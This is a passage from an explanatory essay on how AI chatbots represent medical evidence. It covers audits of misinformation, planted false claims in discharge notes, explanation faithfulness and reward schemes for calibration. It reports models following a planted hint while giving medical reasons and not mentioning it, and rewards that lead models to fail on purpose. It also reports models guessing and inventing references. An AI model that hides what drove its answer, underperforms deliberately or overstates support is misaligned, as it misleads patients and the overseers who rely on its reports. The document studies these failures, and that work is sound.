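The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. One possible reason is that companies and enthusiasts promote many products in the last three areas by explaining how they are supposed to work, with little outcome data. The audit can't confirm this because it rated accuracy and completeness but didn't record what kind of support each claim had.

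Tiller and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that would push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common it is. Half of the answers were problematic, but that rate is for difficult, leading questions and may not hold for medical answers in general.

### False advice in hospital notes

A chatbot may also receive a false claim from a document. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They used real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added to each, 140 health myths collected from social media, and short clinical scenarios that doctors had checked. In one altered note, the invented recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk.

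*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai, which led the work, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. But a comment from *The Lancet*, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, matches the larger numbers.

With a neutral prompt, the models accepted the false claim nearly a third of the time overall and almost half the time in discharge notes. They accepted it much less often in social media posts and the doctors' scenarios. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o did best, and models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One model appeared to accept very few false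 claims only because it didn't answer in the required format.

Under the neutral prompt, the models' task was to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, so "accepting" a claim meant failing to flag it. That failure is worrying in a tool meant to check notes, but it isn't the same as repeating the claim to a patient.

Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says in Mount Sinai's statement that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* also cites the study as evidence of "clinical language shielding", in which medical terms make a false claim look credible. The difference in how often models accepted false claims from notes and from social media is weak evidence that style was the cause, because the claims differed too. Unlike an invented line about cold milk, popular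 myths have often been publicly refuted. The doctors' scenarios were also written in clinical language, but models rarely accepted the false claims in them.

A better comparison is between versions of the same claim with different arguments attached. Appeals to authority made the models more likely to accept a claim, while appeals to popularity reduced acceptance to about one in eight. This is reasonable evidence that an appeal to authority can make a model less critical. To measure the effect of clinical style, researchers would have to put the same false claim into both a discharge note and a social media post.

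### What newer models do

Neither study shows how often the leading models of late 2026 overstate support. The audit's chatbots are nearly two years old, and the best model in the Lancet study came out in 2024. Larger models resisted false claims better, which gives some reason to expect improvement. But a model can get better at rejecting false claims and still overstate weak findings, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that several newer models wrote broader summaries than older ones.

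Newer results are mixed, and most come from small tests. In *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which plants false claims in questions, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 94.7% accuracy and GPT-5 was consistently accurate. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that every model tested, including GPT-5, rejected all eleven myths. These myths are widely refuted, so the test is little evidence of how models would judge a plausible treatment that nobody has tried.

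*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* audited chatbot answers about a wrist injury. It found inaccurate or misleading statements in 4 of 11 answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4 of 11 from Copilot, but in none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. Eleven answers are too few to show that a chatbot is reliable. A chatbot with a 20% chance of a mistake in each answer would still give eleven correct answers about 9% of the time.

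Citations can also make weak support look stronger. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18% and 50% of its references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 between 10% and 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which leaves readers less to check but doesn't mislead them about which sources exist.

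### Was the rationale the reason for the answer?

Models usually explain their advice. An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the answer, but an unfaithful one can still be accurate and sensible. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness of explanations from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams.

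In the first experiment, each model explained its answer in up to five steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. Afolabi and colleagues then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, so the researchers conclude that many of the stated steps were probably not the real reasons for it.

This conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A typical question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair, pale skin and unusual white blood cells. A doctor could honestly cite all four signs and still reach the same diagnosis from any three. Removing one passage at a time can't show whether a step played no part or whether other clues can replace it.

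Accuracy fell slightly for all three models when steps were removed, although Afolabi and colleagues also say that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. They calculated the harm rate among answers that were right at first and the improvement rate among those that were wrong, and far more were right. ChatGPT-5 began with 92 right and 8 wrong. The published figures imply that, on average, a removal made about five of the 92 wrong and corrected two or three of the 8.

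The second set of results is much more convincing. The researchers added a line to the prompt naming a wrong option as the correct answer, then checked whether the model followed the hint and whether its explanation mentioned the hint.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% of cases |
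| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The researchers know the hint changed the answers because they added it themselves. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always gave medical reasons instead of mentioning the hint. The software that searched for mentions of the hint could have missed subtle ones, though its results matched people's judgements in spot checks. A model might be justified in following the hint, since a user who supplies an answer could have a good source for it, but it should still disclose the hint's influence. Otherwise, the reader takes the explanation for an independent medical judgement. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but still followed it, so disclosing the hint did not make its answers more accurate.

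All three models have since been replaced, and a hint that names the answer is more obvious than the hints in most real questions. People more often hint at an answer by asking why a treatment works instead of whether it does.

### A rationale in place of a missing trial

An unfaithful explanation does limited damage when good trials support the claim. If an assistant says that aspirin helps after a stroke from a blocked artery but gives a reason that didn't influence its answer, the reader can ignore the reason and look up the trials.

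When a claim has not been tested in a trial, an explanation may be its only support. For example, someone might ask why a supplement protects memory, and the assistant might answer that it reduces inflammation in the brain. If the wording of the question led to that answer, the explanation is no evidence for the claim, as with the earlier assistant that could explain any drug's success. It can still look like a second opinion to the reader, even though the assistant has only repeated the question's assumption and added some biology. *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes that causal explanations and scientific language make false claims more plausible.

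One objection is that an argument's quality doesn't depend on why somebody made it. This is true of a mathematical proof, even if its author guessed the theorem first, because a reader can check every step. Mechanistic arguments in medicine can rarely be checked this way, because a reader can't check for a mechanism that the assistant never mentioned. The reader has to trust that the assistant looked for reasons against the claim, and an assistant that starts from the answer has little reason to do so.

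Refuting the reason an assistant gives for its advice may also fail to correct the advice. Suppose an assistant recommends a supplement because the user seemed to expect it, but says the reason is that it reduces inflammation. Given evidence that it doesn't, the assistant may just offer a different mechanism, whereas a doctor who recommended the supplement for that reason should change the recommendation.

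The check described earlier, asking the assistant why the same treatment would fail, can expose this. A checker should also ask a neutral question to see which conclusion the assistant reaches without a hint.

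## Training a model to report support accurately

Assistants are usually trained with rewards for answers that are correct or that people like, so a model gains little by admitting doubt. With a small change to the reward, a model scores best by reporting its probability honestly, and small models trained this way have become much better calibrated. The same mathematics applies to support labels. It isn't clear whether anyone has trained a language model on such labels yet, but one experiment in biology comes close.

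### Why guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the answers can be checked, the usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of correctly guessing the year of a trial. A guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy however small the chance is. Adding "I'm only 10% sure" doesn't change the score, which depends only on whether the answer is correct.

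One remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use a scheme that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed. It sets a threshold *t* and gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns this on average:

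*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The result is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so abstaining scores better.

Wu and colleagues put a random threshold in each training prompt, but the model hardly adjusted its behaviour to it. The model also refused too often when the threshold was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty.

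### Adding a Brier term

A more successful approach asks the model for an answer and a probability, and scores both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It subtracts a Brier penalty, the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and what happened:

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

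Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a true probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), as with any Brier score. Subtracting this from *p* gives the expected reward:

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average score by stating the honest probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, stating 100% scores 0.20 and stating 30% scores 0.27. An honest model's average score is *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

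Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence for a confident answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| System | Correct | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other tests |
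|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model judging its answers | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have given near-certain confidence for almost every answer. Its Brier score and calibration error both equal the share of answers it got wrong, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

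The improvement is smaller than the calibration error suggests. A model that gave every answer a 62% chance of being right would have a Brier score of about 0.24, so RLCR's score of 0.21 shows only a modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the six other tests, its stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

### Two related methods

Wu and colleagues arrived at the same reward in a different way. They asked the model for a confidence *q* and imagined users with every possible threshold *t* from 0 to 1. A user sees the answer if *q* is at least *t* and "I don't know" otherwise. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward, since 1 − (1 − *q*)² equals 2*q* − *q*².

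Their 4-billion-parameter model learned from mathematics problems. On a hard mathematics test, the option to abstain raised the logarithm of its ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. On a test of factual knowledge, the small model was about as well calibrated as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. A model can therefore learn to recognise what it doesn't know without learning more facts. The three larger models are now old.

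Wu and colleagues also trained the model to flag individual steps in a solution as uncertain, using only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. This is closer to what support labels require, because a medical answer can contain both well-tested and untested claims. The improvement was smaller, at 0.183 on the same scale. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.019.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to report its confidence without reinforcement learning. After the model answers, the method computes the Brier penalty for each possible confidence score from 0 to 100 and averages the penalties, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each score. This average is the loss. If the model puts 70% on "90" and 30% on "50" and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.64. The model minimizes its expected loss by putting all the probability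 on the score closest to its true chance of being right.

ConfTuner helped some models much more than others. Averaged over five tests, it reduced the calibration error from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model and from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model. On the type of question used in training, the Llama model's error fell from 0.48 to 0.04, while the Qwen model's was still 0.42 after training.

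### Rewards that teach models to fail on purpose

A reward that gives calibration too much weight can backfire. The simplest way for a model to be perfectly calibrated is to give an absurd answer and state 0% confidence. Under a Brier penalty alone, this incurs no penalty, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success, reported at 60% confidence, incurs an average penalty of 0.24.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards to see which ones cause this. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on questions like those Damani and colleagues used. The harder questions were generally those with missing passages.

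| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward of an honest answer to *p*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the model's chance of being correct. This is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model gets a higher expected reward on those questions by failing on purpose. The logarithmic penalty creates the same incentive when *p* is below about 65%, so it did more damage. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 on questions they could have attempted.

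The damage also depended on the questions. The doubled penalty made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Even a reward with a mathematical guarantee against encouraging deliberate failure cut accuracy on easy problems in the second set from 53% to 33%. The guarantee applies to the best possible behaviour under the reward, which training doesn't always find.

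### Preference training and current models

Assistants also learn from people's preferences. Raters compare two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to get high scores from that model. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. Under the usual formula, confident wording then raises an answer's score by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The assistant learns to drop its hedges because this bonus is the same whether the claim is true or false.

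Raters would find this especially hard to avoid with medical claims. They can see within seconds that an explanation is clear, but finding out whether anyone has tested the treatment could take an hour. There is some evidence of the general effect. Damani and colleagues cite studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. Igoe and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for a similar effect of alignment training. Neither measured whether preference training makes models present mechanisms as trial results.

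Preference training can also teach a model caution if the preferences reward it. A method called LACIE uses this approach to encourage a model to sound less certain when it is likely to be wrong. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, LACIE reduced the Llama model's average calibration error from 0.28 to 0.24, a much smaller reduction than ConfTuner achieved.

Laboratories ask for calibrated answers. The 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The RLCR reward produces the same order. If "confident" means 95% and "hedged" means 60%, the five outcomes receive rewards of about 1.00, 0.84, 0, −0.36 and −0.90. But a model could follow this ranking perfectly without mentioning what kind of evidence it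 has.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The table combines the firm's results from September to November 2026 with one figure from its *All evaluations*.

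| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessed when it failed to answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

OpenAI's rate fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra and then rose somewhat with GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer models don't always guess less. The rate is also a poor guide to the total number of errors. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gets 10% of all questions wrong. One that answers 30% correctly and guesses on a tenth of the rest gets only 7% wrong, but is much less useful.

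The firm's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals. This is the same as setting Kalai's threshold at 50%, so a model can raise its score by answering whenever it is more likely than not to be right. For medical advice, many readers would want a higher threshold.

### A scoring rule for support labels

All these methods train a model to report only the chance that its answer is correct. Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show what the answer is based on.

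The Brier score extends to this case if the model gives a probability for each possible label instead of a single probability. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each label's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 2.

A model might be asked to label the claim that oestrogen plus progestin prevents coronary heart disease in healthy women aged 50 to 79. For simplicity, this example uses only three labels: "trial outcome" (trials measured the outcome and support the claim), "mechanism only", and "tested and failed". The correct label is "tested and failed", because the Women's Health Initiative found more heart disease among women on hormones. Suppose that, given what the model has learned, the true probabilities of the three labels are 20%, 30% and 50%, respectively.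 The table compares four reports the model could give.

| Report | Trial outcome | Mechanism only | Tested and failed | Score on this claim | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Evenly split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Certain of the likeliest label | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Overclaim | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.34 | 1.04 |

The honest report's score on this claim is 0.2² + 0.3² + (0.5 − 1)², or 0.38. Claiming certainty happens to score better here, but it would score worse over many claims like this one, because half of the time another label would be correct. In general, if the true probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ and the model reports *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the expected score is:

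sum of (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)² + sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The model can't change the second sum, and the first is zero only when every reported probability is honest.

This guarantee has two limits. The model learns to predict graders' labels, so it will also learn their mistakes. Where experts disagree, as they do about aducanumab, the best report is the share of experts who would choose each label. The guarantee also assumes the claim is fixed. If an assistant writes its own answer and then labels it, it can improve its score by leaving out claims that are hard to label. This is another form of failing on purpose, so training also has to reward answering the user's question.

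Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with diagnoses in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. Their model gives three possible diagnoses with a confidence for each, such as 40% for tuberculosis and 30% each for pneumonia and bronchitis. The reward counts the correct diagnoses and subtracts the average Brier penalty. The trained model's three diagnoses included 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one at a time. But its top diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Anyone who trains a model to give several labels should check that the main answer doesn't get worse.

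### Penalising overclaims more heavily

Wrongly labeling a treatment as supported by trials is usually more dangerous than wrongly labeling it as unsupported. But tripling the penalty for overclaims would reward the model for understating support. If there is a 50% chance that trials support a claim, for example, the model would get its best expected score by reporting 25%. Readers would then have to guess how far to correct every label.

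The thresholds that Wu and colleagues used offer a better way. A reader with a high threshold relies only on claims that seem almost certain, so misleading that reader does more harm. The reward can therefore give more weight to high thresholds. If the weight increases in proportion to the threshold, and *q* is the stated probability that trials support the claim, the reward becomes:

- 3*q*² − 2*q*³ if trials do support it;
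- −2*q*³ if they don't.

With a true probability *p*, the expected reward is 3*pq*² − 2*q*³. Its slope is 6*q*(*p* − *q*), which is positive when *q* is too low and negative when *q* is too high, so the honest probability is still the best one. Tan and colleagues prove that this holds for any positive weighting of the thresholds, with mild conditions. The new reward changes how much each error costs:

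| Stated chance that trials support the claim | Cost if they don't: Brier | Cost if they don't: new reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 1.46 |

If the true chance is 50%, stating 70% now loses 0.076 on average compared with stating 50%, and stating 30% loses 0.044. Under the Brier reward, both lose 0.04.

This works with three labels if the model's report is split into two yes-or-no questions: whether trials support the claim, and whether the claim is either supported by trials or untested. The model's score is the sum of the rewards for the two questions. The overclaim in the table of reports puts 70% on "trial outcome" for a treatment that failed, and loses 2.14 points compared with a perfect report. The opposite error, putting 70% on "tested and failed" for a treatment that trials support, loses 1.76. With ordinary Brier scores for the two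 questions, each error would lose 1.30.

Tan and colleagues tested several rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily, though not this exact one. Models generally became less overconfident as the penalty grew heavier. On the questions with missing passages, one of these rewards gave accuracies of 62.0%, 41.6% and 20.1% at the three levels of difficulty, almost the same as training for correctness alone. These results are encouraging, but the models were small and none of the tests involved evidence labels.

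### Forecasting real experiments

Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI for research, has trained models to judge biological hypotheses from experimental results. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, which has 96,000 training hypotheses in three areas and another 6,000 for testing.

| Area | Example of a hypothesis | Result that supports it |
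|---|---|---|
| Drugs and cancer cells | Encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in one type of cancer cell | A statistically significant rise of more than about 40% |
| Genes that cancer cells need | One type of cancer cell needs the gene DIS3L to grow | Removing the gene has at least half the effect of removing a typical essential gene |
| Human genetics | A DNA variant lowers a measure of fats called phospholipids | A very strong statistical association in the stated direction |

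For each hypothesis, the researchers held back the experiment that tested it directly. They gave the model up to 16 other results, some closely related and some irrelevant, and asked for the probability that the missing experiment would support the hypothesis. The encorafenib question included two results for the same drug and gene. The gene's activity had fallen in lung cancer cells and risen in skin cancer cells. The missing experiment found a rise, but a biologist could probably have explained either a rise or a fall.

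The researchers trained three versions of an open model, Qwen3 30B, and called them Ibis0. Two versions state a probability in text, and their reward is 1 minus the Brier penalty. The third is a classifier that outputs a number directly and learns from a logarithmic score. None of them needs an extra reward for correctness, because the hypothesis is fixed and the model can't replace it with an easier one.

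| System | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 before training, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
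| Qwen3 before training, immediate answer | 0.334 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

On average, the two leading models scored worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, though Igoe and colleagues describe them as comparable. Claude Opus 5 did better than this forecaster on human genetics (0.202). Both models could rank hypotheses fairly well, so their poor scores came mainly from the probabilities they assigned.

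Those probabilities were too low. The researchers call this underconfidence, which here means that GPT-5.6 Sol doubted the hypotheses too much, not that it was too unsure of its answers. Yet the same model guessed on 92% of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly. A model can be overconfident in one task and underconfident in another, so training it to sound more cautious everywhere would be a mistake.

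The scepticism may also have been partly reasonable. Only about 9% of the drug results and 10% of the gene-removal results in the original data were positive, but the researchers chose hypotheses so that half were supported. A model that expected the usual share of positives would give probabilities too low for this test. Consistent with this, both leading models were best calibrated on human genetics, where the data came from a catalogue of mostly positive findings. But telling models to start from 50% helped only a little and made them worse at ranking.

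A simple correction removed most of the gap in Brier score between Claude Opus 5 and the Ibis0 classifier. The researchers fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers to each model's probabilities in each area, using half of the test questions to correct the other half. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.277 to 0.200, and the Ibis0 classifier's fell from 0.177 to 0.171. Training therefore improved the ranking of hypotheses, but much of the original difference came from the scale of the probabilities. Both the correction and the training need known results from the same area, and the training used far more of them.

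### What carried over to new areas

Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third to see whether the skill was general. They separated the improvement in how well its probabilities matched the results from the improvement in how well it distinguished supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

| Area left out of training | Brier score | Calibration gain kept | Gain in telling hypotheses apart kept |
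|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and cancer cells | 0.254 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.234 | 64% | 0% |
| Human genetics | 0.299 | 58% | −7% |

Calibration mostly transferred, but the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones did not. In two of the three areas, the trained model still did no better than always answering 50%. Even the transfer of calibration may not show that the model learned anything general about evidence. The researchers point out that half of the hypotheses were true in every area, so a model could stay calibrated by continuing to answer near 50%.

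A model trained on claims about heart drugs, each labeled by how well supported it is, might learn how often trials support such claims and apply that rate to nutrition, where it could be wrong. The model would probably also need labeled examples from nutrition to learn which nutrition claims are well supported.

The researchers also revealed the results one at a time and recorded how far each one changed the model's probability. Every model changed its probability too much on average. Measured in log odds, the untrained Qwen3 giving immediate answers moved about eight times as far as the outcomes justified. Training nearly eliminated this in the version of Ibis0 that also answers immediately, but the classifier still moved more than twice as far as it should. The classifier made the best forecasts, but the order of the evidence influenced it more than it influenced the other two trained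 versions. A model can therefore reach a good final probability without weighing each result properly, and an assistant that names the evidence behind its answer needs to do both.

Some test results had appeared as evidence during training, a possible flaw that affected 53% of the human genetics questions, 10% of the gene-removal questions and less than 1% of the drug questions. Removing these questions changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so the overlap doesn't explain the improvement.

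Igoe and colleagues also used Ibis0 to choose the next experiment, by estimating how much each option's result would reduce the model's uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way provided about 2.5 times as much information as the one chosen by the best of the leading models. But they measured information with the same Ibis0 classifier that helped make the choice, which favours their method. When they measured how quickly the probability moved towards the truth, their method was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. Ibis0 also did no better than other models when asked to choose an experiment without the calculation.

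EDB-Bio makes fewer distinctions than support labels do. The model gives one probability, and all hypotheses that aren't "supported" are grouped together. Most of these had an inconclusive result, and the rest had a significant result in the opposite direction. Under support labels, the first group would be "unsettled" and many of the second would be "failed".

### Examples for training on labels

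Some classifiers have learned from graded claims, including the probes for medical evidence and the small text classifier for climate statements described earlier. But they only sort existing text. No well-known assistant seems to have been trained directly on evidence grades, or on matched pairs of tested and untested claims, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist.

The claims collected for *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* would be risky training data, because their style reveals their sources. But they show one advantage of training on labels. The truth of about two-thirds of the claims is marked as uncertain, usually because the only evidence is a single trial. These claims can't be used to reward correct answers, because nobody knows whether they are true, but a grader can still record what evidence exists and use that to reward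 correct labels.

Changing only the date of a claim is one way to make matched pairs that don't differ in style. The flecainide claim labelled earlier could appear once dated 1982, before CAST, and once dated 1992, after it. The wording is otherwise identical, so the model has to learn when the trial took place and what it found.

The list of medical reversals could supply many such pairs, once someone checked what evidence each practice had before its trial. The training set would also need at least as many practices that later trials confirmed. With reversals alone, a model could earn a high reward by learning that every treatment fails when tested.

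## Using retrieval and fixed rules to assign labels

A developer can have software search for studies and work out a claim's label from what it finds, instead of asking a model how well supported the claim is. The model still reads the studies, but a program applies fixed rules and keeps a record that people can check. In tests, this works well when a recent review answers the question and the search finds it, but less well when the software has to judge how well a trial was run or what an empty search means.

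### One question, step by step

Suppose a healthy woman of 62 asks whether hormone tablets would protect her heart. The model drafts this answer: "Yes. Oestrogen improves cholesterol, so oestrogen plus progestin helps to prevent heart disease." The system checks the draft before she sees it:

1. **Split the draft into claims.** One is that oestrogen improves cholesterol. Another is that oestrogen plus progestin prevents heart disease in healthy women of about her age. The remaining steps follow this second claim.
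2. **Search.** The system looks for systematic reviews, randomised trials and other studies, using several names for the treatment. It saves each query, the database, the date and the results.
3. **Record what each study did.** The table below shows two of the entries.
4. **Assign the label.** The program checks whether a randomised trial measured this outcome, for this treatment, in people like these. The Women's Health Initiative did, and its interval rules out any benefit, so the label is "trial outcome, failed, high".
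5. **Rewrite the sentence.** The answer becomes: "No. Oestrogen improves cholesterol, but in a large trial, women who took oestrogen plus progestin developed more heart disease than women on placebo."

| Study | Design | Treatment | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who did or did not take oestrogen | Observational | Oestrogen | Deaths | Fewer deaths on oestrogen, except from cancer |
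| Women's Health Initiative | Randomised trial | Oestrogen plus progestin | Coronary heart disease | 1.29 times the rate on placebo (1.02 to 1.63) |

The model can still make mistakes when it splits the draft or reads a study. For example, it might drop the word "healthy" and attach the label to a broader claim. But a person can find that mistake by comparing the record with the trial report.

The record also has to show which studies support which claims. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a source can influence an answer without supporting it. The observational study may have led the model to first write "yes", but it tested a different treatment and measured a different outcome. Listing every page the model opened would make the answer look better supported than it is.

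Running a search for every claim takes time, so a system could start with the claims that a probe flags as weak. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* suggests the same approach for human checkers.

### Grades that can only go down

Many answers combine several claims to reach a conclusion, and the conclusion needs a grade too. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, proposes grading each piece of evidence as "verified", "supported", "plausible" or "speculative". The system may lower a grade but never raise it, so a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise.

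A claim can become "verified" only if a tool fetches a fact from a source and a rule approved beforehand defines what that fact means. For example, the tool may find "alabama" in a table column that the rule defines as containing the names of states. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then checks each step of the reasoning. The model can add its own ideas, but only as "plausible" or "speculative". If it can't produce a valid proof, the system declines to answer.

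Here is how the rule would treat the argument for flecainide before CAST:

| | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats | Verified |
| Premise | People with more extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly | Verified |
| Premise | Suppressing the extra heartbeats prevents those deaths | Plausible |
| Conclusion | Flecainide prevents sudden deaths | Plausible at most |

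A model writing in 1988 could have cited good studies for the two verified premises and presented the conclusion as established. The rule blocks this because the argument also needs the untested premise. If the model leaves that premise out, the conclusion no longer follows and Lean rejects the proof.

Ren tested the system on questions about single tables, not on medicine. The questions came with formal translations prepared in advance, and the system answered all 120 correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools got 114 right. When Sonnet 4.6 had to translate the questions itself, the system got only 84% right, fewer than the model got without the proof checker. Some of the shortfall came from ambiguous questions and refusals to answer, but in 3.3% of cases the model had translated the question wrongly.

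The system did better when Ren altered tables to contradict common knowledge, for example by making Mont Blanc lower than a neighbouring peak. It followed the altered tables in all 40 tests with Sonnet 4.6, while the model using the same tools without the checker followed them in 34.

### What the weakest-premise rule gets wrong

Checking a claim against its source isn't enough if the source is a bad study. The flawed French study of hydroxychloroquine reported that the drug cleared the virus, and a tool could verify that the paper reported this. If the system has a rule that turns "the paper reports a benefit" into "the drug works", it will mark the second claim as verified. Ren acknowledges that a wrong interpretation rule can lead a system to certify a wrong claim. The system therefore needs to judge how well researchers ran a study before using its result as a premise.

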